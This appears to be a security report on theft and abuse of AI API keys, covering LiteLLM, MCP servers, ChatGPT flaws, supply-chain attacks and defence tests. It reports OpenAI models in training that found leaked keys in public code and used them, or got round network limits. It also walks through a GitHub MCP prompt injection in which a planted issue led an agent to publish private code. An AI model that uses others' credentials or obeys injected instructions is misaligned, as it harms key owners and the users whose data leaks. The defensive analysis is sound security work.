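The study cannot rank providers by safety, even privately. A provider where no one tried to use the bait may be secure, or it may have an intruder who wants business documents and ignores AWS keys. Dragos also sells security products, so it has an incentive to overstate threats, but attempts to use unique secrets are much harder to exaggerate than a risk score.

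### AI agents that look for keys

On November 1, an attacker used ARTEX to check some of the keys stolen in the Dragos study. ARTEX is an open-source program in which AI agents look for weaknesses in computer systems and exploit them. Its developer released it in July 2026 for authorised security testing. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), criminals had been using it since at least August, and in some intrusions they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

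Amazon observed ARTEX through MadPot, its worldwide network of decoy servers. Moses (2026) reports in *Amazon Threat Intelligence observes threat actors running cybercrime campaigns with ARTEX AI agents* that the decoys captured requests from ARTEX agents between October 3 and November 5. The requests included the agents' operating memory, the notes an agent keeps about what it is doing.

Amazon probably received the notes because an attacker mistook a decoy for an unprotected model server and used it for free. ARTEX has no model of its own, so its agents have to send their instructions, notes and results to an outside model with every request. The relays set up by Liu and colleagues collected other people's Codex sessions in much the same way.

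AI agents were looking for API keys on servers running LiteLLM and Dify, according to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*. LiteLLM is router software, and Dify is a platform for building LLM applications. Both store keys for model providers and other services.

ARTEX users need model access, so they could use stolen keys to run more attacks. Saving money this way is probably not their main motive, since McDaniel estimates that such an agent costs its operator only a few dollars in model use. Selling model access, or using the other services the keys give access to, could be worth much more.

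Amazon has strong evidence of what these attackers wanted, because an agent's notes record its goals more directly than a log of login attempts does. Its evidence of how often they succeeded is much weaker. The decoys held nothing real, and Application Security Standards notes that the account doesn't come from a victim's investigation. The FBI describes real victims of ARTEX, including South Korean financial institutions, but the campaigns it highlights involved stolen personal data and access to backup customers' systems, not keys for language models.

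The captured notes probably also overrepresent careless attackers. An attacker who paid an ordinary provider for a model would have had no reason to send an agent's memory to a decoy.

A decoy on the open internet also attracts far more irrelevant traffic than a secret hidden in one prompt. According to older AWS figures, MadPot detected more than 100 million potential threats a day and classified about 500,000 of them, or 0.5%, as malicious. Amazon therefore has to judge which contacts matter, whereas Dragos could treat almost any use of a planted password as a sign that someone had read the prompt.

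Withdrawing the software seems to have had little immediate effect. ARTEX's developer took down the original on October 8, five days after Amazon's first capture, and the decoys were still recording its agents four weeks later. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. The FBI thinks the real number of installations is much higher, because many will be on private networks.

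## Flaws researchers demonstrated in named products

Decoys can reveal what attackers try, but they hold nothing of value. Researchers find out whether an attack works on a real product by trying it themselves, and they report the result to the vendor. A successful demonstration proves that an attacker could have reached something valuable in one product at one time, but not that anyone else did or that similar products have the same flaw. Researchers usually pick popular products and seldom publish their failures, so a collection of demonstrations is a poor guide to how common flaws are.

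The six cases below involve different faults. Several of the researchers who found them sell security products, but a vendor that fixes a flaw in its own product has usually confirmed that the flaw was real.

### Login flaws in ChatGPT plugins

Salt Security (2024), which sells API protection, found three flaws in how ChatGPT plugins handled logins. All three involved the short code that a service issues when a user approves access. Those plugins no longer exist, but MCP servers now use the same kind of login.

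| Where the fault was | What went wrong | What the victim had to do | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | It accepted an approval code for a plugin the user had not chosen | Open a link | Messages that ChatGPT forwarded to the attacker's plugin |
| PluginLab, a framework for building plugins | It issued a code for any user ID the caller supplied | Nothing | The victim's account with the plugin |
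| Several individual plugins | They sent the code to whatever return address the link contained | Open a link | The victim's account with the plugin |

The flaw in ChatGPT let an attacker connect a victim's ChatGPT to a plugin using the attacker's own credentials, whereas in the usual account takeover the attacker logs in as the victim. The code returned during installation was genuine, so checking its authenticity would not have helped. ChatGPT needed to check that the user returning the code was the one who had started the installation.

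The PluginLab flaw was probably the most serious, because the victim did not have to make a mistake. SC Media reports that the researchers demonstrated it on AskTheCode, a plugin for asking questions about a user's GitHub repositories. An attacker could use the flaw to access the victim's private code.

A later survey by Zhou and colleagues found that 28 of 119 MCP servers had a fault similar to the return-address flaw. This helps show whether the flaw was typical, which Salt Security's announcement alone cannot do.

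The flaws were in code written by OpenAI, PluginLab and the plugin developers, and a user who connected GitHub to ChatGPT might have had to rely on all of them. Salt Security says they fixed the flaws quickly and that there was no evidence of exploitation. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a login with a genuine code can look normal in a service's records.

### A ChatGPT endpoint that could flood websites

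In January 2025, Benjamin Flesch, a security researcher in Germany, reported that outsiders could use ChatGPT to flood a website with requests. One of ChatGPT's API endpoints accepted a list of links, which OpenAI's crawler visited. According to SiliconANGLE's *ChatGPT API vulnerability could enable large-scale DDoS attacks, security researcher warns* (2025), the endpoint did not limit the number of links. An attacker could fill the list with links to one site and did not need an account or API key.

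Claburn reported in The Register that a single request to OpenAI could produce anywhere from 20 to 5,000 or more visits to a site. At 5,000, ten requests a second would produce 50,000 visits a second, if OpenAI's servers could keep up. Claburn noted that this might not be enough to take a given site offline. The traffic would come from OpenAI's crawler on several ranges of Microsoft Azure addresses, so a site that blocked it might also block visits requested by real ChatGPT users.

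Flesch's advisory, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, rates the flaw's severity at 8.6 out of 10. The score reflects only disruption, since the flaw exposed no data. The flaw is unusual among these cases because the victim could be someone who had never used ChatGPT.

According to CyberInsider, Flesch reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft and received no response. CyberScoop later reported that Flesch said OpenAI had addressed the problem.

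### Requests from inside OpenAI's network

The creator of a custom GPT Action chooses an address for OpenAI's servers to contact. Jacob Krut, a security engineer at Open Security, found that OpenAI did not properly validate these addresses, according to CyberMaterial's *ChatGPT Flaw Exposed Core Infrastructure* (2025). The flaw allowed server-side request forgery against Azure's metadata service, an internal service that gives credentials to the machines Azure hosts.

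Krut reached the internal address by combining two ordinary features. The first was the redirect, a reply in which a web server sends the caller to a different address. OpenAI's servers accepted a public address and then followed a redirect from it to the internal one, so checking only the first address is not enough to prevent the attack.

The second feature was the API key setting. Azure's metadata service answers only requests that include a particular header, an extra labelled line in the request. This helps protect the service because someone who can choose only a request's address normally cannot add a header. But Actions let creators name a header for their API key and set its value. Penligent, a security vendor, explains that Krut used this setting to supply the header Azure required.

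The metadata service returned an access token for the identity that ChatGPT's servers used on Azure. Krut stopped at that point and reported the flaw. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI rated it high severity and quickly patched it.

Krut proved that an outsider could obtain the token but did not test what it gave access to. Its access depended on the permissions OpenAI had given the identity, which could have been broad or very narrow. CyberMaterial's title therefore somewhat overstates the evidence, although OpenAI's rating suggests that the company took the risk seriously.

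A similar fault appeared in LibreChat, another chat application with an Actions feature. NVD's *CVE-2025-69222* describes a version that by default did not restrict which services Actions could contact, so agents could reach internal components. These two examples suggest that the mistake is easy to make when users can supply addresses, but they are too few to show how common it is.

### One token for thousands of hosted MCP servers

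Smithery is a registry of MCP servers that also hosts them for their developers. In June 2025, GitGuardian found that an attacker could take control of all the other hosted servers by submitting one of their own.

Developers submitted servers to Smithery as code repositories, each with a settings file that specified which folder to build from. Smithery accepted folders outside the repository, a flaw known as path traversal. GitGuardian chose the folder above its repository, and that folder turned out to be the home directory of the account that ran the builds. Because developers also wrote the build instructions, GitGuardian could make the build send files from that directory to an outside server.

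One of the files contained a token for Fly.io, the cloud company where Smithery ran the servers. The build process needed the token only to store finished software packages, but the token also gave control of the machines that ran them. Fly.io used one type of token for both purposes and relied on customers to limit its permissions. Smithery had not done so, which made the leak much more serious, although separate token types would have made this mistake less likely.

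The token gave GitGuardian access to 3,243 apps, most of them MCP servers, and let it run commands on them with full administrator rights. To show the risk to users, GitGuardian recorded traffic to one server and found a client's API key for Brave's search service.

GitGuardian extrapolates from one captured key to conclude that an attacker could have stolen secrets belonging to thousands of clients. This is plausible because the token worked across the whole account, but some of the apps were part of Smithery's own infrastructure. Many of the MCP servers may also have handled few valuable keys, since Zhou and colleagues found that most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations.

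GitGuardian reported the flaw on June 13, 2025. Smithery replied that day, replaced the token and partly fixed the flaw on June 14, and finished the fix on June 15.

GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. If someone had, the clients' keys could have stayed valid for a long time, because most of the servers used long-lived API keys instead of OAuth tokens.

### Private code leaked without a bug in the server

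GitHub's official MCP server lets an assistant read and change a user's repositories. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed how an outsider could use it to obtain private data. Anyone can usually post an "issue" (a problem report or suggested improvement) on a public GitHub repository. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner posted one in which they complained that the project's author was not widely recognised. They suggested fixing this by reading the author's other repositories and writing about the author in the public one.

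An agent working for a repository's owner read an issue, followed the proposal in it, and published information from the owner's private repositories. A single MCP server provided the combination that makes this possible, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" in *GitHub MCP Exploited*: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out.

Invariant Labs called this a critical vulnerability affecting the GitHub integration. But its researchers also said the problem was architectural and not the fault of GitHub's server code, according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also notes that the demonstration did not use a bug in the server. It is therefore debatable who should have prevented the leak.

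There is a good case that GitHub was not at fault. The server received a valid token and carried out calls that the token allowed, with no way to detect whether the owner or a stranger's text had prompted them. The owner had chosen to give the agent access to both public and private repositories, and could have refused the calls when the application asked for approval. GitHub also had no control over the model, which treated a stranger's comment as an instruction.

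GitHub could arguably have foreseen this outcome, because it offered tools for reading strangers' comments, reading private code and publishing text, all under one token. Invariant's researchers suspected that many users choose "always allow" when asked to approve actions, as most users of the decoy relays had evidently done. Even users who approve each kind of call separately may not understand what the calls can do in combination. GitHub could have limited each session to one repository by default.

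The most reliable immediate remedy was for the owner to use a token that covered only the public repository, which would have worked regardless of how the model behaved. But users often keep the default settings, so the companies that choose those settings can prevent many more leaks than careful individuals can. GitHub could not have solved the whole problem, because an assistant with access to private code and a separate email tool could have leaked the code by email.

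The same disagreement arose over ChatGPT plugins, when OpenAI told Yan and colleagues that fixing plugin APIs anyone could call was outside its scope. The faulty code belonged to the plugin developers, so it was clear who could repair it, whereas in the GitHub case each part worked as its maker intended.

As a result, GitHub had nothing to patch in the usual sense. Arora, in *Exfil through an approved tool*, found no CVE ID or public response from GitHub. Another user reported reproducing the attack in August 2025 but also received no official reply. A company that checks only CVE records for its software would not learn about this risk.

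### Why LiteLLM's denylist failed

Companies often run the LiteLLM router on their own servers and give each user a gateway key, so users never need to see the provider keys. OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, describes how any user with a working gateway key could obtain the provider keys.

The flaw came from a feature that lets a request specify where LiteLLM should send it, for instance to a private copy of a model. If a user supplied an address and LiteLLM attached the company's stored key, whoever ran the server at that address received the key, which made LiteLLM a confused deputy. A user could also make LiteLLM send forged requests to internal services.

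This made a leaked gateway key much more dangerous, because a thief could use it to obtain the provider keys that served everyone.

LiteLLM's developers had tried to prevent such attacks with a denylist, a list of parameters that users are not allowed to set. Researchers repeatedly found ways around it.

| Disclosure | Protection at the time | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-6587, September 2024 | None for this parameter | An address in an ordinary chat request |
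| Escape's tests, April 2026 | A ban on two parameter names at the top level of a request | The same names inside another field, and an address under a different name |
| CVE-2026-59823, September 2026 | A ban on the same two names | An address inside a field for the user's own configuration |
| CVE-2026-84377, August 2026 | A longer list of banned names | Names not on the list, nested fields, and values in the web path or form data |

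OSV's *CVE-2024-6587* (2024) records the original flaw, in which LiteLLM sent its OpenAI key to the address in the request. Escape, a security-testing company, later examined the check meant to prevent this. The check looked for `api_base` and `base_url` at the top level of the request, but some LiteLLM functions took the address from a nested field, so a request could pass without that address being checked.

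Escape confirmed that three functions in LiteLLM would contact an address the caller chose. Ordinary users could reach one, and only administrators could reach the other two. The test of the function open to ordinary users showed that LiteLLM would fetch the address but did not show it sending a provider key. LiteLLM's maintainers told Escape they already knew about the problem.

A denylist works only if it covers every dangerous parameter in every place where the software accepts it. If five parameters matter and each can appear in four places, there are 20 combinations to block, and the check that Escape examined would have covered two of them. Each new feature that accepts an address adds more combinations, and its developer may not know that the denylist exists.

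An allowlist, which permits only named parameters, is safer than a denylist when developers forget a parameter. Leaving a harmless parameter off an allowlist causes an error that users will report, whereas leaving a dangerous one off a denylist lets the request succeed, and nobody may notice the theft. But an allowlist needs frequent updates in a program that supports many providers, each with its own parameters.

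It may be better to tie each stored key to the address it belongs to. LiteLLM could then let a user choose another destination but would remove the company's key before sending the request. According to OSV, LiteLLM applied the user's parameters without clearing the stored key. Removing the key would protect it even if the denylist missed something, although LiteLLM would still need a separate restriction on internal addresses.

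*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) reports that LiteLLM released fixes in August 2026 for nine version series, from 1.88.6 to 1.96.2. However, LiteLLM's advisory page listed only versions below 1.94.0 as affected, so an operator running 1.95.0 could have wrongly concluded from it that the installation was safe.

The advisory also suggested turning off the setting that lets users supply their own connection details. Crosley read the code of version 1.95.0 and found that the setting was already off by default. Turning it off activated the denylist, which did not work properly. The advisory's other suggestions, such as giving gateway keys only to trusted people, were more useful.

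OSV rates the severity at 6.5 out of 10, lower than Flesch's score for the website flood, even though this flaw exposed credentials. The score is lower partly because the attacker needs a gateway key, and partly because it includes only harm to LiteLLM, while Flesch's score included harm to other systems. Including that harm would raise the LiteLLM score to 7.7, which seems reasonable because the stolen keys give access to accounts at other companies.

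Eleven LiteLLM flaws, including this one, entered a database of Python software vulnerabilities on October 1, 2026, but Crosley found that most had been public since June. Two of the other ten were authentication flaws in versions before 1.84.0, so an attacker might not have needed a gateway key on those versions.

OffSeq's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) listed no known exploitation of the flaw as of December 1, 2026, but warned that a lack of evidence does not establish safety. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes more than 2,700 attempts to use an earlier variant of the attack against decoys between April and June. Crosley advises operators to replace their provider keys as well as upgrade if anyone they did not fully trust had a gateway key for an affected version.

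## Incidents in which attackers abused API access

Most accounts of these incidents come from the victim, who may not know everything that happened or may not want to publish it. Most of the cases below date from 2026, and nearly all involved stolen credentials.

### A stolen key at METR

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lost an API key to an attacker in March 2026. METR (2026) describes the theft in some detail:

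1. A researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server, which held a key to METR's account for publicly available models.
2. The researcher controlled the agents through a web application written largely by AI. It was supposed to require a Google login, but a bug silently turned the login off, and the system was open to the internet for several days.
3. An attacker found the site, probably by searching lists of newly registered websites for words related to AI agents.
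4. The attacker asked an agent for its API key and got it. The attacker also added a login key to the server in order to be able to return.
5. Over three weeks, the attacker used model access worth about $600,000.

METR did not have to pay, because the model's developer had given it free credits. But this also meant that there was no bill to alert anyone, and METR could not set a spending limit on the key. Its staff were used to heavy usage and meaningless error messages from large evaluations, but they eventually realised that a large increase in usage did not come from any evaluation.

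METR believes that the attacker saw no sensitive information. It does not identify the attacker or explain what the attacker used the models for.

The agent should not have disclosed the API key, but the missing login was the more important failure. An attacker who could add a login key to the server could probably have read the API key without the agent's help.

In May, other attackers, or perhaps the same ones, spent some time looking for weaknesses in METR's public systems. They used AI agents heavily, tried stolen passwords, requested OAuth tokens and sent phishing messages to staff. METR had received a tip that they seemed to want money and might be after access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally published a database query tool with a bug that exposed unpublished evaluation data. An independent researcher reported the bug and received a bounty. The attackers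 had tested the same tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they noticed the bug.

### Keys stored by other companies

Many companies give their model API keys to outside services that test or host their applications. An attacker who breaks into one of these services may get many customers' keys at once.

Comet runs Opik, a service that uses language models to grade the answers of other models. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how an intruder used Opik between October 24 and 26, 2026, to take 29 of Comet's own keys for OpenAI and Anthropic. The intruder started with a user API key from an inactive account, which had no administrator rights but could reach a few internal test workspaces. The intruder then exploited a flaw in Opik's settings for model providers to take the 29 keys.

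Comet has not explained exactly how the flaw worked, but Opik now requires users to re-enter the API key whenever they change a provider's address. This fix strongly suggests that an attacker could previously change the address while keeping the stored key, so that Opik would send the key to the attacker's server. LiteLLM's CVE-2026-84377 was a similar flaw.

Comet learned of the theft from an AI provider that had noticed unusual activity. Based on its access logs, Comet says the intruder did not reach customer data or customers' keys. It also says it has no evidence that its own systems leaked the inactive account's key. It is unknown how the intruder obtained that key or how much any later model use cost.

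Braintrust, another company that evaluates AI applications, discovered suspicious activity in one of its AWS accounts on May 4, 2026. The company advised all its customers to replace the provider keys they had stored there, according to Security Affairs' *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*. SecurityWeek reports that the incident affected at least one customer and that three others saw suspicious spikes in their AI usage.

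Several similar breaches followed in the autumn. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that 1.4% of OpenCode Console users may have had their keys leaked. Poireault's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) also describes this as possible exposure, which is weaker evidence than actual misuse.

The evidence of misuse is better for Northflank, a cloud hosting company. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) quotes the company's October 30 warning: "Assume all environment variables have been decrypted." Environment variables often hold API keys. Northflank said users had reported unauthorised use of their AI keys, but it had not disclosed how the attackers got in or how many customers they affected.

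### The market in stolen model access

In *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, Arghire (2026) links the autumn breaches to LLMjacking, in which thieves run models at someone else's expense and some resell the access. Smith, in *AI Token Jacking*, reports that Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found criminals feeding stolen keys into grey-market proxy services within minutes of obtaining them. These proxies are routers whose operators pay nothing for the models, so they can charge very little. Customers may not know that their requests are billed to the owners of the stolen keys.

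Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* notes that attackers have also used stolen AI access in their own operations. The ARTEX agents in Amazon's decoy study may have done the same.

The known losses range from thousands of dollars to almost a million. In February 2026, someone used a Google Cloud key belonging to three developers in Mexico to run up about $82,000 in Gemini charges in two days, according to Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. The developers normally spent $180 a month and said Google had not offered to reduce the bill.

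Another developer posted a first-hand account, *~$2200 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from leaked client-side key*, on Google's developer forum. The dashboard showed about 100,000 successful requests in a single day, along with 1.25 million failed ones. The developer argued, plausibly, that a script had tried different request formats until one worked.

The thief at METR used about $29,000 of credits a day, less than the $41,000 a day in the Mexican case. METR's total was much larger because the theft lasted ten times as long. A spending limit or a quick alert can therefore matter more than how fast a thief can use the key.

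The size of the market is hard to estimate from such cases. Okta lists three thefts, worth nearly $1 million, $600,000 and $25,000. The second is almost certainly METR's and the first is probably the one Unit 42 investigated, so a few large thefts may account for much of the coverage. The amounts also overstate the thieves' income, because they reflect the providers' normal prices and a grey-market proxy has to charge less. On the other hand, a thief who takes a small amount from each of many keys may never appear in a report.

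The clearest sign of demand is how much effort attackers now put into finding these keys, including two attacks on LiteLLM.

### The malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026

Developers usually install LiteLLM's router software from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry of Python code. Anyone who can publish there under LiteLLM's name can run code on its users' machines. On March 24, 2026, attackers did this by publishing versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

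According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code collected cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys and environment variables, encrypted them, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, found that version 1.82.8 also contained a file that ran automatically.

Accounts conflict on how the attackers published these versions. LiteLLM first suspected that someone had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. FutureSearch thought LiteLLM's author was "very likely fully compromised", because the owner's GitHub account had closed a public report about the malware while hundreds of bots filled it with spam. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) instead attributes the attack to an API token that leaked through Trivy, a software security scanner.

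LiteLLM's later account, *Security Townhall Updates* by Dholakia and Jaff (2026), largely resolves this:

1. LiteLLM's automated build system used Trivy to check its code but had not fixed which version to use, so it ran a version that attackers had already altered.
2. All steps of the build shared one environment, which contained long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI.
3. The altered scanner copied those credentials.
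4. The attackers used them to upload the malicious versions directly to PyPI, without going through LiteLLM's normal release process.

The first suspicion was reasonable, because to an outsider a release made with a stolen publishing token looks much like one from a hijacked account. The Trivy explanation is the best supported, because PyPI and LiteLLM both give it and could examine the systems involved. It does not fully explain the closing of the report on GitHub, for which the attackers may have needed another credential. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* also found that the attackers had used stolen credentials, but described the exact machine and channel as unconfirmed.

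The accounts also conflict on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, while PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the registry and because the first user report arrived after 1 hour and 19 minutes.

During that time, PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads. One automated system may download the same package many times a day, so this figure is not a count of victims. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time fetched the newest version automatically. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the router, was safe because it pinned its components to specific versions.

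According to Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys*, a bug in the malware made it start new processes endlessly until the computer crashed. Developers noticed the crashes, not the theft, so the attack might have lasted longer if the malware had worked properly.

### The second compromise, in October

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March, but attackers got through it again seven months later. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a file that LiteLLM published by mistake on May 27, which contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff soon noticed and removed the file, and they identified the key as one they needed to revoke, but nobody revoked it.

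An attacker used the key on October 10. The agent system held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and that token gave the attacker control of all the organisation's repositories. The attacker also used this access to steal tokens from two engineers.

LiteLLM normally required one engineer to start a release and a special account, tied to a device in its office, to approve it. A few days earlier, it had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could publish urgent fixes. The attacker had stolen several identities and could therefore start the release as one person and approve it as another. The attacker could also have used the owner's token to remove the rule, but that would have left more obvious traces.

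LiteLLM later acknowledged that its own system had built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0 on October 21. The signature was genuine, so checking it would not have revealed the attack. This time the attack also reached the public Docker images, but not the private version for enterprise customers. The package stole cloud credentials, developers' secrets and AI provider keys, according to Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026).

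LiteLLM froze the PyPI release after about 1 hour and 43 minutes and removed the Docker images about an hour later. In *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, Martin (2026) reports some 49,000 downloads, citing the cloud security company Wiz. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they could run. Jensen and Wang found that the attacker had looked mainly for keys to model APIs inside LiteLLM's own systems.

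No organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach when Martin wrote on October 26. The attacker is unidentified. Investigators linked the March attack to a group called TeamPCP, and Australian police have charged two men they allege are members.

Attackers have also exploited flaws in LiteLLM's code. In June 2026, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added CVE-2026-42271 to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. *Is LiteLLM Safe to Use?* (2026), from Tetrate, which has a rival product, counts two LiteLLM flaws on the list. CISA requires reliable evidence of exploitation before it lists a flaw, so an entry is stronger evidence of attacks than a CVE ID alone, but it does not show how many victims there were or what they lost.

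### Connected applications that gave access to other companies

In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens from Drift, Salesloft's AI chat assistant. Many of Drift's customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their sales and support records. According to Google's threat researchers, the attackers used the tokens to copy records from hundreds of companies over roughly ten days and searched the records for passwords and cloud keys. Salesloft traced the theft to an earlier break-in to its GitHub account.

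In September 2025, the security company Koi reported an attack through postmark-mcp, an unofficial MCP server that let AI assistants send email through the Postmark service. The package behaved properly for 15 versions, and then its developer added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. Users had given the server permission to send their mail, so the developer did not need to steal a token or trick a model. The number of emails copied is unknown.

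An AI tool's OAuth access also led to a breach at Vercel, a web hosting company, in 2026. OX Security reports that a Vercel employee had connected the tool, Context AI, to a work Google account and let it read everything in the employee's Google Drive. Context AI disclosed that an intruder had obtained some of its users' OAuth tokens.

Vercel published a security bulletin on April 19. AI Stats' *Security Notice* (2026) reports that one Vercel customer responded by replacing its internal credentials, though it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed its users' data. Trend Micro (2026) notes that someone had publicly reported a leaked-credential alert before Vercel's disclosure, so customers may have been at risk for some time without knowing it.

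The attack probably began on a Context AI employee's computer rather than on any of these companies' servers. Borecraft (2026) cites research by the security company Hudson Rock, which found that the computer was infected with password-stealing malware in February through a download of cheats for the game Roblox. If the attack did begin there, the infection led to a breach at a second company and a precautionary change of credentials at a third.

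The loss at Vercel is unclear. Someone using the name of the hacking group ShinyHunters offered to sell what they said was Vercel's data for $2 million, but the group denied involvement and the seller deleted the post. Because the seller was apparently an impostor, the asking price is poor evidence of what the data was worth or what the seller had.

Companies that specialise in connecting AI agents to other services are exposed to the same kind of theft on a larger scale. Composio, one such company, found an intruder in some of its internal systems in May (Composio, 2026). The company deleted every customer API key created before the late evening of May 22, so customers had to create new ones to restore their service.

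### Models that used leaked keys during training

Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*, reports that OpenAI models in training searched public code for other people's API keys and used them, with no outside attacker involved. OpenAI disclosed the case in September 2026 in one of six reports of misaligned behaviour that it published together. Others described models that uploaded data publicly or got around limits on their network access.

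It makes little difference to the owner of a leaked key whether a criminal or a model in training uses it, because the usage looks similar in the logs and revoking the key stops both. But OpenAI's disclosure weakens the common assumption that a leaked key is safe until someone with bad intentions finds it.

### How many attacks depended on a fooled model

The table compares the better-documented cases.

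| Case | Way in | Known result | How it came to light | Did anyone have to fool a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2026 | Control panel with a broken login | $600,000 of credits used in three weeks | Staff noticed high usage | An agent disclosed the key, but the attacker could probably have read it anyway |
| Developers in Mexico, February 2026 | Compromised Google Cloud key | $82,000 in charges in two days | Unusually high charges | No sign of it |
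| Comet, October 2026 | Key of an inactive account, then a flaw in settings | 29 provider keys taken | Warning from an AI provider | No |
| Braintrust, May 2026 | Access to an AWS account | At least one customer affected | Suspicious activity in the account | No sign of it |
| Northflank, October 2026 | Undisclosed | Customers' AI keys used | Security alert and customers' reports | No sign of it |
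| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Publishing credentials stolen through a scanner | Malware downloaded 119,000 times | Crashing computers | No |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Master key that nobody had revoked | Malware downloaded 49,000 times | LiteLLM discovered the release within about 80 minutes | No |
| Drift, August 2025 | Stolen OAuth tokens | Records copied from hundreds of companies | Notices from the vendors | No |
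| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Malicious update to a tool | Users' emails copied | A security company examined the package | No |
| Context AI and Vercel, 2026 | Stolen OAuth tokens | Unauthorised access at Vercel | Vercel's bulletin, after an earlier credential alert | No |
| OpenAI's models, 2026 | Leaked keys in public code | Models used other people's keys | OpenAI's disclosure | No |

Ten of these cases involved an outside attacker, and in nine of those the attacker used or took a credential. The exception is postmark-mcp, where the attacker abused access that users had given the software. None of the ten is known to have involved prompt injection. The METR case is the only one in which a model's mistake is known to have played a part.

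Many of the failures were common security mistakes that were not specific to language models. Comet left an unused account with access to internal workspaces, and LiteLLM had an unrevoked key in one attack and shared build credentials in the other. AI mattered mostly because it gave attackers something new to steal that they could use or resell immediately.

These cases do not show that prompt injection is harmless. Attackers may prefer credential theft because it is easier and more reliable than injection, which often fails against recent models. If stolen keys became harder to get or less useful, more attackers might turn to injection. The cases are also not a random sample of attacks, and injection may be unusually hard to notice because the resulting tool calls look legitimate.

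### Thefts that nobody notices

The way these cases came to light suggests that abuse producing neither charges nor unusual usage is missing from the record. A thief who runs a model generates charges, which the owner will usually notice eventually. Providers have their own reasons to watch for unusual usage, and one provider's monitoring led to the discovery of Comet. Okta reports that some providers now automatically log affected users out and remove their payment cards.

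Attackers who only read data don't run up a usage bill. In October 2026, intruders twice broke into systems used by Fireworks, a company that runs models for others. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that they took secrets, billing information and customers' datasets. One of the customers was Notion, which had used Fireworks to analyse how people used its AI features.

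According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks told Notion on November 2 that intruders had accessed some of Notion's data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Fireworks warned on November 6 that customer data might be involved, and on November 8 it confirmed the final list of affected data, which included transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI. Notion notified the affected customers the next day, 16 days after the intruders reached Fireworks' development machines through the second break-in.

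The theft affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and most of the stolen transcripts had no label connecting them to a person or company. The people who wrote them could not have discovered the theft themselves. Notion knew only because Fireworks told it, and Fireworks had to investigate to find out what the intruders had taken.

Suppose there are 100 thefts of model access and 100 thefts of data, and victims notice 90 of the first kind but only 10 of the second. Theft of model access would then appear nine times as common in public reports, although the two were equally frequent. The real detection rates are unknown, so nobody can correct the published cases for this bias.

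Victims also have different reasons to disclose an attack. A developer with an $82,000 bill may go public in the hope of a refund, whereas a company that finds an intruder has accessed its customer records may disclose only what the law or its contracts require. Victims also can't rely on a large bill to alert them to abuse. METR, which had no such bill, took about three weeks to notice.

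## Tests of defences

A spending limit on METR's key would have reduced its loss, but would not have protected the conversations that intruders copied from Fireworks. A developer has four separate problems to solve. The first is verifying that nobody altered a response in transit, and the second is having some reason to believe that its content is true. The third is checking that the user authorised what the model is about to do. The fourth is making stolen credentials of little use, because some will leak anyway.

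### Checking tool calls on the developer's side

A developer who distrusts a router can check each tool call before executing it. Liu and colleagues tested three ways to do this with coding agents, and Crosley reports their figures.

The strictest defence was a policy gate, which blocks shell commands that download from a website or install a package unless the site or package is on an allowlist. In a test with 1,000 harmless commands and 1,000 malicious ones, it blocked every malicious command and 1.0% of the harmless ones. All the false alarms were downloads from mirror sites missing from the allowlist.

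Anomaly screening scores each call for suspicious features, such as risky shell patterns. It flagged 89.0% of plain injections, 50.0% of swapped package names and 50.9% of injections that waited for a trigger. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls. With false positives limited to 1%, it caught 43.5% of plain injections and almost none of the swapped package names.

The third measure logged every request and response, using about 1.26 kilobytes per entry. After an attack, the log shows which sessions went through the router and which credentials to replace, but it does not prevent attacks.

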